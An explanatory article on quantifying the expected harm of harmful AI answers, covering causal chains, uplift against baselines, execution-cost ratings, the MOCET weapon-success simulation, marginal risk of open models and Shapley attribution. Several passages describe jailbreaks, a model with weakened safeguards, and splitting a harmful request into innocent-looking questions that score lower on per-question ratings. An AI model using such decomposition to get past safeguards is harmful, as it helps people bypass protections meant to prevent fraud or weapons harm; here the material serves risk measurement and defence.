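# Estimating how likely a harmful AI output is to lead to real harm

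## Expected harm and the steps between an answer and damage

Expected harm is a numerical estimate of risk. To calculate it, an analyst lists the possible outcomes of an event, estimates how likely each one is and how bad it would be, multiplies the two figures for each outcome, and adds up the products. Regulators have long applied this method to nuclear power and aviation, and researchers now apply it to large language models, the programs behind chatbots. Some of the models' replies would help a person defraud a company, break into a computer network or make a weapon. The expected damage from these replies is difficult to estimate mostly because it depends on what people do afterwards.

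A harmful output is a model's answer that would help someone cause damage if they acted on it. Unlike a threat or a libel, which does damage when it is read, such an answer does damage only if people act on it. An email that impersonates a supplier, for example, harms nobody until the person who asked for it sends it and somebody else believes it and pays. Realized harm is damage that has occurred, and the causal chain is the sequence of events that must all happen for an output to cause it. Chen, Tam and colleagues (2026), in *Expected Harm*, divide the chain into four stages: someone gets past the model's safeguards (the refusals, filters and account bans that stop or slow misuse), the model supplies useful information, the user carries it out, and the harm occurs. They score a single answer by multiplying its severity by the probability that the user carries it out.

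Severity is the size of the damage if an outcome occurs, in whatever unit suits the case: euros for fraud, deaths for a biological attack. Probability is a number between 0 and 1 for how likely the outcome is. With *p* for probability and *s* for severity, the sum is:

Expected harm = (p₁ × s₁) + (p₂ × s₂) + …

If an answer has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a 500-euro loss and a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a 20,000-euro loss, its expected harm is 5 + 20 = 25 euros, most of it from the rarer outcome. This is an average over many such answers, nearly all of which cause no loss. A certain loss of 25 euros and a one-in-a-billion chance of losing 25 billion also have the same expected harm, though few governments would regard them as the same problem. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, acknowledge that their method probably understates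 the total when a few extreme events cause much of the damage, and they recommend modelling those events separately.

### The chain as a formula

Murray and Barrett's team, at the organisation SaferAI, estimate the harm from deliberate misuse with four factors:

Expected harm per year = number of actors × attempts per actor per year × probability that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

If each actor tries at most once, the second factor is the probability that an actor makes an attempt. The team could have merged the first two factors into a single count of attacks, but keeps them separate because AI may affect them differently. It may draw in people who would otherwise have stayed out, or let active criminals work faster.

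An analyst can assign values to these factors only after choosing a threat model, a scenario that names the attacker, the target, the method and the steps to damage. For example, an analyst can meaningfully estimate the chance that an amateur's fake invoice gets past a small firm's accounts department, but not the chance that "a cyberattack" succeeds. SaferAI's researchers build their scenarios by combining types of actor, target and method. In the cyber domain this yields 560 combinations, which they narrow down by asking which are plausible, which have occurred often, and where AI would make a difference.

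In this invented example, a model writes 1,000 scam emails for 500 people with little technical skill, two drafts each. The emails pose as a supplier and ask small companies to pay into a new account. Of the 500 people, 200 send one email each. Spam filters stop 100 of these emails, and ten of the rest convince the clerk who reads them. The companies' own checks stop five of the ten transfers, and the other five go through at 2,000 euros each. The formula gives a loss of 500 actors × 0.4 × 0.025 × 2,000 euros = 10,000 euros.

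### Why the steps multiply

The 0.025 in that calculation is the product of three conditional probabilities, one for each step. A conditional probability is the probability of one event given that another has happened. Of 200 emails, 100 reach the inbox (0.5), 10 of those convince the clerk (0.1), and 5 of the 10 resulting payments go through (0.5). Multiplying these gives 0.025, or 5 in 200. The multiplication works because each fraction is taken only over the cases that passed the step before, so the intermediate numbers cancel.

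Forgetting the condition produces errors that are easy to miss. An analyst might see that 10 of the 200 emails convinced a clerk, write down 5 percent for that step, and multiply it by the 50 percent that reached the inbox. The result, 2.5 percent, is half the true share, because the 5 percent already accounts for the emails the spam filter blocked. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) guard against this error by asking experts how likely a cyberattacker is to succeed at each step given success at the previous one. That is enough for their purpose because they assume that failure at any step ends the attack.

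Help from a model could matter most at the hardest step. In the invoice fraud, that step is convincing the clerk, which largely determines whether the whole attempt succeeds. Its probability is low enough that a tenfold increase is at least arithmetically possible. If a step already succeeds 85 percent of the time, AI can raise the total by less than a fifth even by making that step certain. In the cyber study, Murray and colleagues do not ask experts to estimate AI's effect on factors whose probability is already that high.

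The probabilities of alternative routes combine differently. If the fraudster can also telephone the company, and the call works 2 percent of the time independently of the email, the chance that at least one route works is 1 − (0.975 × 0.98), or about 4.5 percent. In practice the two are unlikely to be independent, because a company that checks its invoices carefully will probably check both. The main factors of the formula can also depend on each other. In their method paper, Murray and colleagues acknowledge that a higher chance of success should attract more attackers, a link that their model leaves out. They also set the probability of unlisted routes to zero for simplicity, although they do not claim to have listed every route.

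Engineers first faced these problems with physical accidents. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has broken reactor accidents into sequences since the 1970s. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, analysts start with an initiating event, such as a break in a cooling-water pipe, and estimate its frequency. An event tree branches forward from that event, with a fork wherever a safety system either works or fails. A fault tree runs backward from the failure of one system to the combinations of smaller faults that could cause it. The analysts multiply the initiating event's frequency by the probabilities along each sequence, then add the results for sequences that reach the same outcome. The NRC's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA)* page describes three levels of a complete assessment: damage to the reactor core, release of radioactivity, and injury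 to people and land. Uncertainty is smallest at the first level and largest at the last, which depends partly on the weather.

The US Federal Aviation Administration's draft *Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM) Handbook* uses the same logic. An engineer multiplies the conditional probabilities that lead from a defect to an unsafe outcome, but can skip some steps if past records cover them. Suppose the defect is a weak landing-gear strut. If records show what share of the people on board die when landing gear collapses, the engineer only has to estimate how often a broken strut leads to a collapse, because that share already includes deaths from later events such as overruns and fires. An analyst of invoice fraud could likewise use the average loss per convinced clerk, if someone had collected that figure, instead of modelling each company's checks.

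### Total harm and added harm

The 10,000 euros is the total harm in which the model played a part, which is more than the harm it caused, because some of the 500 people would have tried anyway. Suppose that without the model only 100 of them would have sent an email, written themselves or copied from somewhere, and two of those emails would have led to a payment.

| | With the model | Without it |
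|---|---|---|
| People who want to try the fraud | 500 | 500 |
| Emails they send | 200 | 100 |
| Emails that reach an inbox | 100 | 50 |
| Clerks who believe the email | 10 | 4 |
| Payments of 2,000 euros | 5 | 2 |
| Loss | 10,000 euros | 4,000 euros |

The added harm is three payments, or 6,000 euros, which comes to 6 euros for each of the 1,000 answers. FAA engineers call this kind of added harm incremental risk. A jammed emergency exit does not cause a crash but makes one deadlier, so FAA guidance tells them to count only the deaths that a working exit would have prevented. Total harm is closer to what a fraud investigator can see, since case files show that a criminal used a chatbot but rarely show what the criminal would have done without it. A developer deciding whether to release or restrict a model needs to know the added harm, because only that part changes with the decision.

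The right-hand column is the baseline, meaning what the actor would have had without the system, whether from the web, books, other people or other AI models. Uplift is how much having the AI system changes an actor's chance of success, or total harm, compared with a stated baseline. The baseline has to be explicit because uplift can depend on it. If a rival chatbot would have written equally good emails for the same people, the right-hand column would show five payments and the added harm would be zero. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer whose danger threshold refers to uplift "beyond other publicly available research or tools". That wording sets a baseline, but the paper criticizes the developer for never stating how much uplift counts as "material".

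*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) describes how organisations use the word "uplift" differently. The research institute RAND counts any increase in human performance from access to AI, the UK AI Safety Institute confines uplift studies to harmful tasks that bad actors might carry out, and OpenAI has used the term for the gain from one model version to the next. The word also suggests an improvement, but a model that gives a fraudster bad advice could lower the fraud's chance of success, so estimates of uplift have to allow for negative values.

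Even with one definition and one baseline, the invoice example yields more than one measure of uplift. The risk ratio, which is the success rate with assistance divided by the rate without it, is 1.25 among those who send an email (2.5 percent against 2 percent). Among all 500 people it is 2.5 (1 percent against 0.4 percent), because the model doubled the number of senders. In the cyber study, Murray and colleagues distinguish efficacy uplift, the ratio of success probabilities, from volume uplift, the ratio of the numbers of attacks. Here they are 1.25 and 2, and their product is the overall 2.5. To estimate how much each contributes, the researchers compare the logarithms of the ratios, which add up to the logarithm of the overall ratio. By this method, about three quarters of the increase in this example comes from volume, which a trial that compared only the quality of the emails would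 miss.

### Per answer, per user, per year

The added harm of 6,000 euros comes to 6 euros per answer, or 12 euros per user, since each of the 500 people asked for two drafts. If the model writes 40,000 such emails a year with the same results, the added harm is 240,000 euros a year. Which figure to use depends on the decision. A developer choosing how strictly to refuse such requests needs the figure per answer, while one deciding whether to close a suspicious account would look at the figure per user. A regulator or an insurer would ask for the annual figure.

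Using a figure in one unit to answer a question about another causes confusion. Suppose the developer improves its filters and halves the added harm per answer to 3 euros, while growing use triples the number of such emails to 120,000. Annual harm still rises, from 240,000 to 360,000 euros. The choice of denominator also matters. Spread over a billion replies of every kind, most of them about recipes and homework, the original 240,000 euros comes to 0.00024 euros per reply, which looks negligible although the losses are the same. An average per user can instead overstate the harm a typical user causes, if a few practised criminals account for nearly all the payments.

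FAA engineers have made this distinction for years. They calculate fleet risk, the number of deaths to expect across all affected aircraft over their remaining life, and individual risk, the chance of fatal injury per flight hour. Managers consider both because a defect on a small fleet can be dangerous for those on board and still add few deaths to the total. Where some flights are riskier than others, the engineers may calculate individual risk for that subset instead of the average. Both figures are only as accurate as the failure rate used to calculate them. The National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022) warns that ignoring the uncertainty in that rate could mislead safety decisions.

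None of these numbers can be calculated from a count of harmful answers alone. In the invoice example, that count is 1,000. It would be the same whether all five payments would have happened without the model, making the added harm zero, or none would have, making it 10,000 euros. It would also be the same if nobody had sent an email.

The usual safety measurements cover only the early part of the chain from answer to damage. A refusal rate, the share of harmful requests that a model declines, helps determine how many harmful answers people receive. A capability score, a model's result on a set of test tasks, gives some indication of how useful those answers might be. Neither measures how many people go on to send the message, how good the company's checks are, or what the fraudsters could have written themselves.

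## How likely a user is to act on a given answer

A developer reviewing a harmful answer can read the conversation but usually knows little about the user. The developer therefore has to estimate execution likelihood, the probability that the user does what the answer describes, from the text alone. Chen and colleagues do this by rating the act's difficulty, which they call execution cost. It reflects the expertise, equipment and time the act requires, as well as its legal risk. They assume that people are less likely to carry out harder acts.

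A language model assigns the ratings. The researchers gave each request to gpt-oss-120b, a model that OpenAI has released for anyone to download, along with this scale:

| Cost | What the act takes | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing, because the request harms nobody | |
| 1 | Basic internet skills at most | Writing a threat, copying a scam template |
| 2 | Some technical knowledge | Setting up a fake website, using ready-made hacking tools |
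| 3 | Solid technical expertise | Building custom malware, making illegal drugs |
| 4 | Advanced skills and significant resources | Coordinated cyberattacks, nerve agents |
| 5 | Rare expertise and extensive resources | Biological weapons |

The instructions to the model mention skill and resources but not time or legal risk. To check the ratings, the researchers compared them with human ratings of 115 requests. The model gave the same rating as the people for 68 percent of requests and came within one point for 96 percent. The people also judged difficulty from the text, so this agreement shows that the model applies the scale much as they do, but not how hard the acts are in practice.

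### What people ask for and what models refuse

Chen and colleagues rated how difficult it would be to carry out the acts described in harmful requests from LMSYS-1M and WildChat, two public collections of real chatbot conversations. The average rating was 1.35 in one collection and 1.13 in the other. If every harmful request scores at least 1, then at least 87 percent of those in the collection averaging 1.13 have the lowest rating. Requests in safety benchmarks, the test sets that researchers use to measure refusals, average about 1.83, which is 1.47 times the average for real requests. Refusal rates from benchmarks therefore give difficult acts more weight than they have among real requests.

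The gap between real and benchmark requests is about 0.6 points, and the rating model's average error against the human ratings is 0.36. Errors in both directions would mostly cancel out over a large collection, but a consistent tendency to overrate the more formal wording of test prompts would remain. The low averages also leave out people who avoid public chatbots because they have something serious to hide.

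The researchers then asked which requests models refuse. They found that models refuse costly requests more reliably than easy ones, a pattern they call inverse risk calibration because the models are most lenient about the acts that people could most easily carry out. They report the results by severity and cost for one of OpenAI's gpt-oss models (the figure's caption names the 20-billion-parameter version, the text the 120-billion one). At severity 3 on a scale from 0 to 5, the model answered these shares of requests:

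| Cost | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests answered | 34.4% | 6.9% | 1.1% | 1.0% | 0.7% | 0.0% |

The first figure is suspect because severity 3 covers help with chemical and biological weapons, while a cost of 0 means that a request harms nobody. No request can fit both ratings, so one of them was probably wrong for these requests, and many of them may have deserved an answer. Even without that column, the model answered easy requests more often than hard ones, though it answered only about 1 in 14 at cost 1 and 1 in 90 at cost 2. The share hardly changes at higher costs. Part of the difference could also come from severity, since one level covers a wide range and the higher-cost requests within it may describe worse acts.

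To explain the pattern, Chen and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to predict whether a small model, Meta's Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, would refuse a request. At the last layer, the probe predicted refusal for about a tenth of severity-1 requests and about 80 percent of severity-3 requests. The share did not rise steadily with cost. It was a little over 60 percent at cost 1, a little over 40 percent at costs 2 and 3, and about 80 percent at cost 5. The researchers conclude that the model represents severity but not cost. The results also complicate the claim about leniency, because the probe predicted refusal more often for the easiest requests than for moderately difficult ones.

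### From a cost rating to a probability

A cost rating describes what a person could do, not how likely they are to do it. In the invoice example, sending an email would have had a cost rating of 1 for all 500 people, but only 200 sent one. The request would also get the same rating whether it came from a novelist, a curious teenager or a fraudster. Ratings of advice to ordinary users have a similar problem. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) rates the likelihood of harm from 1 to 7, and its example of virtually certain harm is advice to stop taking prescribed medication immediately. That harm is close to certain only if the reader follows the advice.

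The cost rating has some merit because difficulty limits what people do, and a developer can judge difficulty without knowing who is asking. If two acts attract similar people with similar motives, more of them will probably complete the easier one. The argument is weaker when the motives differ, as with sending an insult and poisoning a relative, both of which may take little skill. Chen and colleagues did not follow any users to see who acted, so the link between cost and behaviour remains an assumption.

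Execution likelihood is defined as depending on the answer, but the rating model sees only the request. A vague paragraph and a complete plan tailored to the user's situation therefore get the same rating if they answer the same question. Answers can be more or less harmful than the requests behind them. *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (Hu, Wei and Atluri, 2026) compared human ratings of prompts and responses that involved sexual content, self-harm, hate or violence. Some harmless prompts received answers with unrequested harmful detail, and some answers kept to the topic but were more severe than the question. A developer could reduce this problem by rating the answer as well, though this would take more work.

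#### Multiplying ratings

Multiplying severity by likelihood scores can rank harms wrongly, because the ratings put acts in order without measuring how far apart the levels are. Suppose an analyst turns cost into a likelihood score by subtracting it from 6. A scam email with a severity of 2 and a cost of 1 scores 2 × 5 = 10. A request for help with a weapon that could threaten civilisation, rated 5 on both scales, scores 5 × 1 = 5. But if each level of severity meant ten times as much damage, and each level of cost made the act a third as likely, the weapon would do 1,000 times the damage at 1/81 of the probability. Its expected harm would be about 12 times that of the scam.

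The two ratings also overlap. The instructions for rating severity tell the model to consider how hard the information is to find elsewhere and how much expertise a person needs to use it, so difficulty can count twice when the ratings are multiplied.

Some comparisons avoid the conversion problem. If two acts are equally severe, the easier one has the higher expected harm, whatever the exact numbers, as long as people are less likely to carry out harder acts. The refusal figures for severity 3 support this kind of comparison. Comparing a scam with a weapon requires the actual probability and damage of each.

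In July 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published a draft scale for rating jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model past its safeguards. It scores each jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack and how easy it is to find, then adds the scores. Each level of the result is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Adding is reasonable on such a scale because adding logarithms is the same as multiplying the underlying quantities. The result is a severity level, not a probability. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed a similar rating in November 2026, as Ferreira (2026) reported in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*.

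An AI rater can also rank answers in roughly the right order but score them too high or too low. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to score how usable models' harmful answers about chemistry and biology were, and compared its scores with those of three experts. The rank correlation was 0.63 (1 would be an identical order), but the AI rater scored the answers 18.4 points higher than the experts on a 100-point scale. The researchers therefore use its scores to rank models, not to measure absolute risk. They also don't combine their measures of knowledge, resistance to misuse and harm into one number, because the units differ.

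#### The missing baseline

Chen and colleagues' score does not account for what the user could have done without the answer. Their scale rates copying a scam template as the easiest action, and so the most likely, although a person who can copy a template has little need for a chatbot. The score can therefore be high even when the answer adds almost no harm.

The baseline against which harm is measured can change which option is better, even when every probability is known. *Quantifying Harm* (2022) gives a medical example in which one treatment always leaves a patient at half of full health, while another either restores full health or fails completely. Suppose the second treatment fails 10 percent of the time. Measured against full health, the first treatment has an expected harm of 0.5 and the second 0.1, so the second is better. Measured against half health, the expected harms are 0 and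 0.05, so the first is better.

Anthropic's draft scale gives a jailbreak a score of zero if it offers an attacker nothing beyond existing tools, whatever its other features. In one example, a jailbroken model finds Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. The jailbreak would be severe if no other tool could find the flaw at the time, but the same behaviour scores zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

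The cost rating leaves out how many extra people act, so a developer would need to estimate that separately. The rating could still be defended as an estimate of total harm, which needs no baseline. Easy acts can also add harm through volume, as in the invoice example.

#### Plans in pieces

Ratings of single questions can also understate how difficult a whole plan is. Chen and colleagues measured how scores changed after a model divided harmful requests into separate questions. The original requests averaged 2.18 for severity and 1.41 for cost. In one set, with about 7.5 questions per request, the average question scored 0.62 for severity and 0.56 for cost. Even the highest cost score among each request's questions averaged only 1.08.

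Splitting a request into separate questions does not make the act easier. A person with seven answers still has to obtain the equipment, fit the answers together and do the work. The averages are also low partly because 0 on the scale means a harmless request. A question rated 0 may look innocent and still concern a very difficult step.

The simplest remedy is to rate the whole conversation, or the goal it appears to serve. Chen and colleagues recommend safeguards that look for harmful intent across a series of requests. Rating whole conversations would take the difficulty of the plan into account, unless the person spreads the questions over several accounts or chatbots.

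### Simulating the attempt

*Monte Carlo Expected Threat (MOCET) Scoring* (Kim and Potluri, 2025) estimates the chance that a person without training would succeed in making a biological or chemical weapon if they followed a model's instructions. It treats each step as a random draw that either succeeds or fails, and the attempt works only if every step does. A Monte Carlo simulation repeats the draws many times to find how often that happens. The method then multiplies this success rate by the average number of people killed or injured in past attacks with the same agent to get the expected number of casualties per attempt.

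To estimate the probability of each step, a program finds the 20 entries in a reference set that are closest in meaning to the step and calculates the share that had a successful outcome. Kim and Potluri tested this on academic benchmarks, where correct answers received higher values than wrong ones. But it is easier to produce a correct statement about chemistry than a successful reaction, and the researchers acknowledge that their score assumes correct information is enough to succeed.

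They applied the method to a version of Meta's Llama 3 8B with weakened safeguards and also asked two PhD-level annotators to estimate the chance of success. In this table, the last two rows multiply the annotators' estimates by the same casualty figures and number of attempts:

| | Anthrax | Sarin |
|---|---|---|
| Average casualties per past attack | 49.6 | 2,315 |
| Chance of success, simulation | 1.18% | 0.82% |
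| Casualties per attempt, simulation | 0.58 | 18.94 |
| Casualties per year at 30 attempts, simulation | 17.5 | 568 |
| Chance of success, annotators | 16.5% | 0.5% |
| Casualties per attempt, annotators | 8.2 | 11.6 |
| Casualties per year at 30 attempts, annotators | 246 | 347 |

A sarin attempt is about 32 times as harmful as an anthrax attempt in the simulation, but only 1.4 times as harmful with the annotators' estimates. Kim and Potluri regard the comparison as indirect support for their method, but the two estimates for anthrax differ by a factor of 14, and no laboratory result shows which is more accurate.

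Small errors in the estimated probability of each step could produce a large error in the estimate for the whole plan. A plan of 20 steps that each work about 80 percent of the time succeeds 1.2 percent of the time. If each step worked 88 percent of the time, the plan would succeed almost 8 percent of the time. Kim and Potluri say that a 10 percent deviation in step probabilities changes the score by only about 1 percent, but their derivation covers the case in which an analyst replaces unequal step probabilities with their average. It doesn't apply when all the estimates are too low.

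MOCET avoids several faults of the cost rating. It scores the answer rather than the request, and it multiplies a probability by a number of casualties, so the product has the form of an expected value. Because every step has to succeed, dividing a plan into easy pieces does not make the whole look easy. But like the cost rating, it has no baseline. Kim and Potluri conclude from the non-zero scores that openly available models can meaningfully lower the barriers for attackers. They do not compare the model with a chemistry textbook, which would also get a non-zero score.

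The simulation also assumes that somebody makes the attempt. For the annual figure, Kim and Potluri assume 30 attempts a year, the number of mass murders in 2017 according to FBI figures. This treats every mass murderer as someone who would follow the model's instructions for a chemical or biological weapon. The annual totals for anthrax and sarin also cannot be added together, because each assumes that all 30 attackers use that agent. Fuller risk models estimate the number of attackers separately. The casualty averages may also be too high, because the list of past attacks does not separate those by states from those by small groups, and an untrained individual would probably do less damage than an army.

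Kim and Potluri call the score an order-of-magnitude estimate. They argue that it is still reliable for judging safeguards because it rises and falls with the threat. That is plausible for a safeguard that makes the instructions less accurate, since lower step probabilities give a lower score. It is less plausible for one that users can get around by trying again, because the simulation assumes that users don't check the instructions or ask follow-up questions.

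## What an answer adds to information already available

Counterfactual uplift compares two probabilities for the same person, with the same goal, money and skill. One, written *p₁* here, is the chance of success with the answer. The other, *p₀*, is the chance of success at the baseline, without the answer but with everything else the person could turn to. Analysts express the gap as a difference or as a risk ratio:

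Difference = *p₁* − *p₀*

Ratio = *p₁* ÷ *p₀*

If an answer raises the chance of success from 0.1 percent to 0.5 percent, it makes success five times as likely and adds four successes per 1,000 attempts. A rise from 20 to 24 percent makes success only 1.2 times as likely but adds 40 successes per 1,000 attempts.

The expected harm an answer adds per attempt is the increase in the probability of success multiplied by the damage per success. If an answer raises that probability by 0.4 percentage points, it adds 8 euros of expected loss per attempt at an invoice fraud worth 2,000 euros. For an attack that would kill 10,000 people, the same increase adds 40 expected deaths per attempt.

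The ratio is useful because it can be the same for one step as for the whole attempt. Suppose an answer raises the chance of completing one step from 1 to 5 percent, and the remaining steps together succeed 10 percent of the time. The overall chance then rises from 0.1 to 0.5 percent. The ratio is 5 for both, while the difference shrinks from 4 percentage points to 0.4. A study of a single step can therefore provide the ratio for the whole attempt, as long as the answer doesn't affect the other steps, but not the difference. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate on biology problems as novices with only the internet. That ratio could describe a rise from 0.1 to 0.4 percent or from 20 to 83 percent.

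### "It is already on the internet"

A common objection to restricting an answer is that anyone can find the same information online. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. The content of the answer is public.
2. This attacker would find it.
3. The attacker would recognise it as correct and understand it.
4. This would cost the attacker no more time, and no more risk of discovery, than asking the model.

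If all four are true, the answer adds nothing. If some are true only part of the time, it can add a lot. Suppose that 10 percent of people who have the content and understand it succeed, and that the model gives it to everyone who asks in a form they understand. With the model, 10 percent succeed. Without it, 60 percent would find the content and half of those would understand it, so 0.6 × 0.5 × 10 percent, or 3 percent, would succeed. The answer adds 7 percentage points even though all of its content was public.

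The argument that an answer adds nothing to information already available holds for widely known facts. A fraudster gains nothing from reading that urgent requests make people careless, because fraudsters already know it. Anthropic applies the same reasoning when it gives a score of zero to jailbreaks that add nothing to existing tools.

An answer can add something new even when every fact in it is public. An email in fluent Danish that names a company's real supplier and copies the layout of its invoices doesn't exist until somebody writes it. The same is true of a plan that puts 20 published facts in order and leaves out those that don't apply to the user's situation. OpenAI rates this kind of assembly as a lower risk than expert help. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a May 2026 document on how the company complies with AI laws, places models that gather public information within a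 field in the lowest tier of biological and chemical risk. The next tier covers help comparable to talking with a specialist, including successful troubleshooting, that a non-specialist would struggle to get from the open internet or manuals.

Public information can still be hard for an attacker to find, because beginners often don't know the terms to search for, and the useful detail may be in a paper about something else. Zhang and colleagues removed much of this difficulty from one of their tasks by giving the novices the key published paper. They say the comparison on that task was closer to interpreting a paper with or without AI than to searching the literature, which probably reduced the measured uplift. A few participants, however, found questions from two of the tests posted in full online, and the researchers ended data collection on one of those tests early.

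Public information can replace a model's answer only if the attacker would recognise and understand it. The web also contains outdated, mistaken and contradictory advice, and a novice has trouble telling which page to trust. A model chooses for the user, though not always correctly, and a confident wrong answer can leave the user worse off than a good textbook would. Static pages help least with troubleshooting, because they cover only the failures their authors thought of. Someone whose attempt has failed can describe what happened to a chatbot and ask what to change. Online forums can provide some of the same help if anyone there is willing to reply.

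Even when the same information is available elsewhere, an AI's answer can change the time and risk involved in getting it. An attacker who could find everything in three weeks may still give up after two days. Time matters especially in fraud, where writing faster lets an attacker send more emails. Asking a chatbot can also raise or lower the risk of discovery. A question on a forum may alert other people, but a company that hosts a chatbot can review the conversation and report the user, so a closely monitored chatbot may be riskier to use than a library. A model running on the attacker's own computer avoids both forum readers and company review.

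A model's help can be useful even when the information is public. Tax law is public, but clients pay tax advisers to select the rules that apply, fit them to the case and correct mistakes. An experienced accountant doesn't need a tax adviser, though. Similarly, the more skilled an attacker is, the closer their chances of finding and understanding the content without the model come to 100 percent, until the model adds little except speed. The argument that public availability makes a model's help worthless is therefore strongest for experts who ask for facts, and weakest for novices who need help with an attempt that has gone wrong.

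### Choosing the baseline

The public-information argument compares the model with the web, but an analyst could choose other baselines. In this invented example, an attacker has a 5 percent chance of success with a new model:

| What the attacker would otherwise have | Chance of success without the new model | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tools | 0.1% | 4.9 points | 50 |
| Web search | 1% | 4 points | 5 |
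| An older AI model | 2% | 3 points | 2.5 |
| A freely downloadable model | 4% | 1 point | 1.25 |
| A rival's current product | 5% | 0 points | 1 |

The model and the attacker are the same in every row, but the model multiplies the chance of success by 50 in the first row and does not change it in the last.

Almost all real attackers have some tools, so the comparison in the first row counts everything that books and search engines already provide as the model's contribution. The comparison with web search measures what AI in general adds, but few attackers today would have the web and no chatbot, so researchers have to construct that baseline artificially. Zhang and colleagues barred their control group from using language models and told them to use the "Web" tab in Google, because ordinary search results include AI summaries.

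Comparing each model only with the one before it can hide a large total increase in risk. Suppose eight successive releases each raise the attacker's chance of success by half a point, from 1 percent to 5 percent overall. A developer that tolerates up to one point per release would approve all eight. If it measured every release from the same starting date, it would notice the problem by the third, when the total increase reaches 1.5 points.

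A freely downloadable model is a more durable baseline than a rival's chatbot, because nobody can recall the copies, while a company can change its chatbot's filters at any time. But a downloadable model may require hardware and technical skill that the attacker lacks. An analyst who uses the model's test score as the baseline could then overestimate what a novice would achieve with it, and so underestimate what the new model adds.

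### The marginal-risk framework

Much of the debate over baselines in AI began with Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They were concerned with open models, whose weights (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour) are widely available. Critics feared that criminals would use them, since the developer cannot monitor or withdraw a copy on someone else's computer. Kapoor and colleagues proposed judging these models by their marginal risk, the risk they add to what closed models or older technologies already make possible. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists the six steps of their method, which would apply to invoice fraud roughly as follows:

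1. Specify the threat model: amateurs send fake invoices to small companies.
2. Analyse the existing risk without open models: fraudsters already have templates and hosted chatbots.
3. Analyse the existing defences: companies have spam filters and payment checks.
4. Present evidence of the marginal risk: an experiment might compare how many clerks believe emails written with and without the open model.
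5. Analyse how hard it is to defend against the added risk: companies might have to telephone a supplier before changing its account number.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

The two steps on defences cover factors that uplift leaves out. A model could double the number of clerks who believe a fake invoice without causing any extra loss, if every company phoned its supplier before paying.

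Kapoor and colleagues concluded that research at the time could not adequately establish the marginal risk of open models for several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons. They attributed some disagreements to studies covering different steps under different assumptions. For example, one researcher might show that a model gives accurate instructions while another correctly points out that textbooks do too.

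Two years later, developers and policy researchers use the term widely. But according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations still do not compare models systematically with existing tools and proprietary models. A comparison made on the day of release is also incomplete, because users can later retrain a downloadable model in ways that weaken its safeguards. The framework recommends deciding in advance what should trigger a new evaluation of the change in risk.

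Marginal risk has a practical advantage over total risk. Catastrophes are rare and data on them are scarce, so it is often easier to say that one model is riskier than another than to say how risky either is, as Williams, Dreksler and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) explain in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (2025). Other industries also compare risks this way. For example, a principle in European transport regulation requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. Williams and colleagues object to a company lowering its safeguards because a competitor's are weaker. They doubt that an airline could persuade a regulator to accept lower safety standards because another airline had killed more passengers. Unlike the transport rule, which compares a new system with good existing practice, the companies' approach can make the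 worst competitor the standard.

### Five developers and one attacker

Suppose an attacker has a 1 percent chance of success without AI and a 5 percent chance with any one of five equally capable models, each from a different developer. Using more than one gives no further advantage. If one developer withdraws its model, the attacker switches to another and still has a 5 percent chance, so each model adds nothing when the other four are available. If all five developers withdrew their models, the chance would fall to 1 percent, so together the models add 4 percentage points.

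| Method | Points per developer | Sum for all five |
|---|---|---|
| Compare each model with the other four | 0 | 0 |
| Compare each model with no AI | 4 | 20 |
| Shapley value | 0.8 | 4 |

The Shapley value is a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among those who produced it. For every possible order of adding the models, the analyst records how much each one contributes, then averages each model's contributions across all orders. Five models can be added in 120 orders, and each comes first in 24 of them. The first model contributes 4 points and the rest contribute nothing, so each model's average is 24/120 × 4, or 0.8 points.

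The method also works when the models differ. Suppose model A alone would raise the chance from 1 to 5 percent, model B alone would raise it to 3 percent, and the two together achieve no more than A. Then A adds 4 points if it comes first and 2 if it comes second, while B adds 2 or 0. Averaging over the two orders gives Shapley values of 3 for A and 1 for B, which add up to the total of 4. This is provably the only rule with four properties: the shares add up to the total, interchangeable contributors get equal shares, anyone who never adds anything gets zero, and the shares for two separate harms can be added together.

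#### The case for each count

Zero is the right estimate for a developer that wants to know what will happen if it alone changes its policy. If stricter safeguards would send every attacker to an equally good rival, they would make the model less useful to legitimate users and protect nobody. A Shapley value of 0.8 doesn't help with that decision, because withdrawing the model would not lower the attacker's chance of success by 0.8 points. The value also depends on the number of developers. If a sixth equal model appeared, each developer's share would fall to about 0.67 while the danger stayed the same.

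But all five developers can reason this way, and then all five models stay available without safeguards. A regulator with authority over every developer should look at the 4 points, since one rule can remove all 4. Comparing each model with no AI shows that each would be enough to create the whole danger by itself. This comparison matters for deciding who must take part in a common standard, but adding up the five results counts the same harm five times. The Shapley value suits questions of division, such as how much each developer should pay into a compensation fund.

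Courts have faced a version of this problem. Williams and colleagues describe a worker who spent time at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two was enough to cause the disease. Each mine's operator could argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway. Some legal systems still hold all five liable, setting aside the usual test of whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's conduct. The Shapley value would assign a fifth of the harm to each mine, because each is equally likely to come second in a random order and so make the exposure sufficient.

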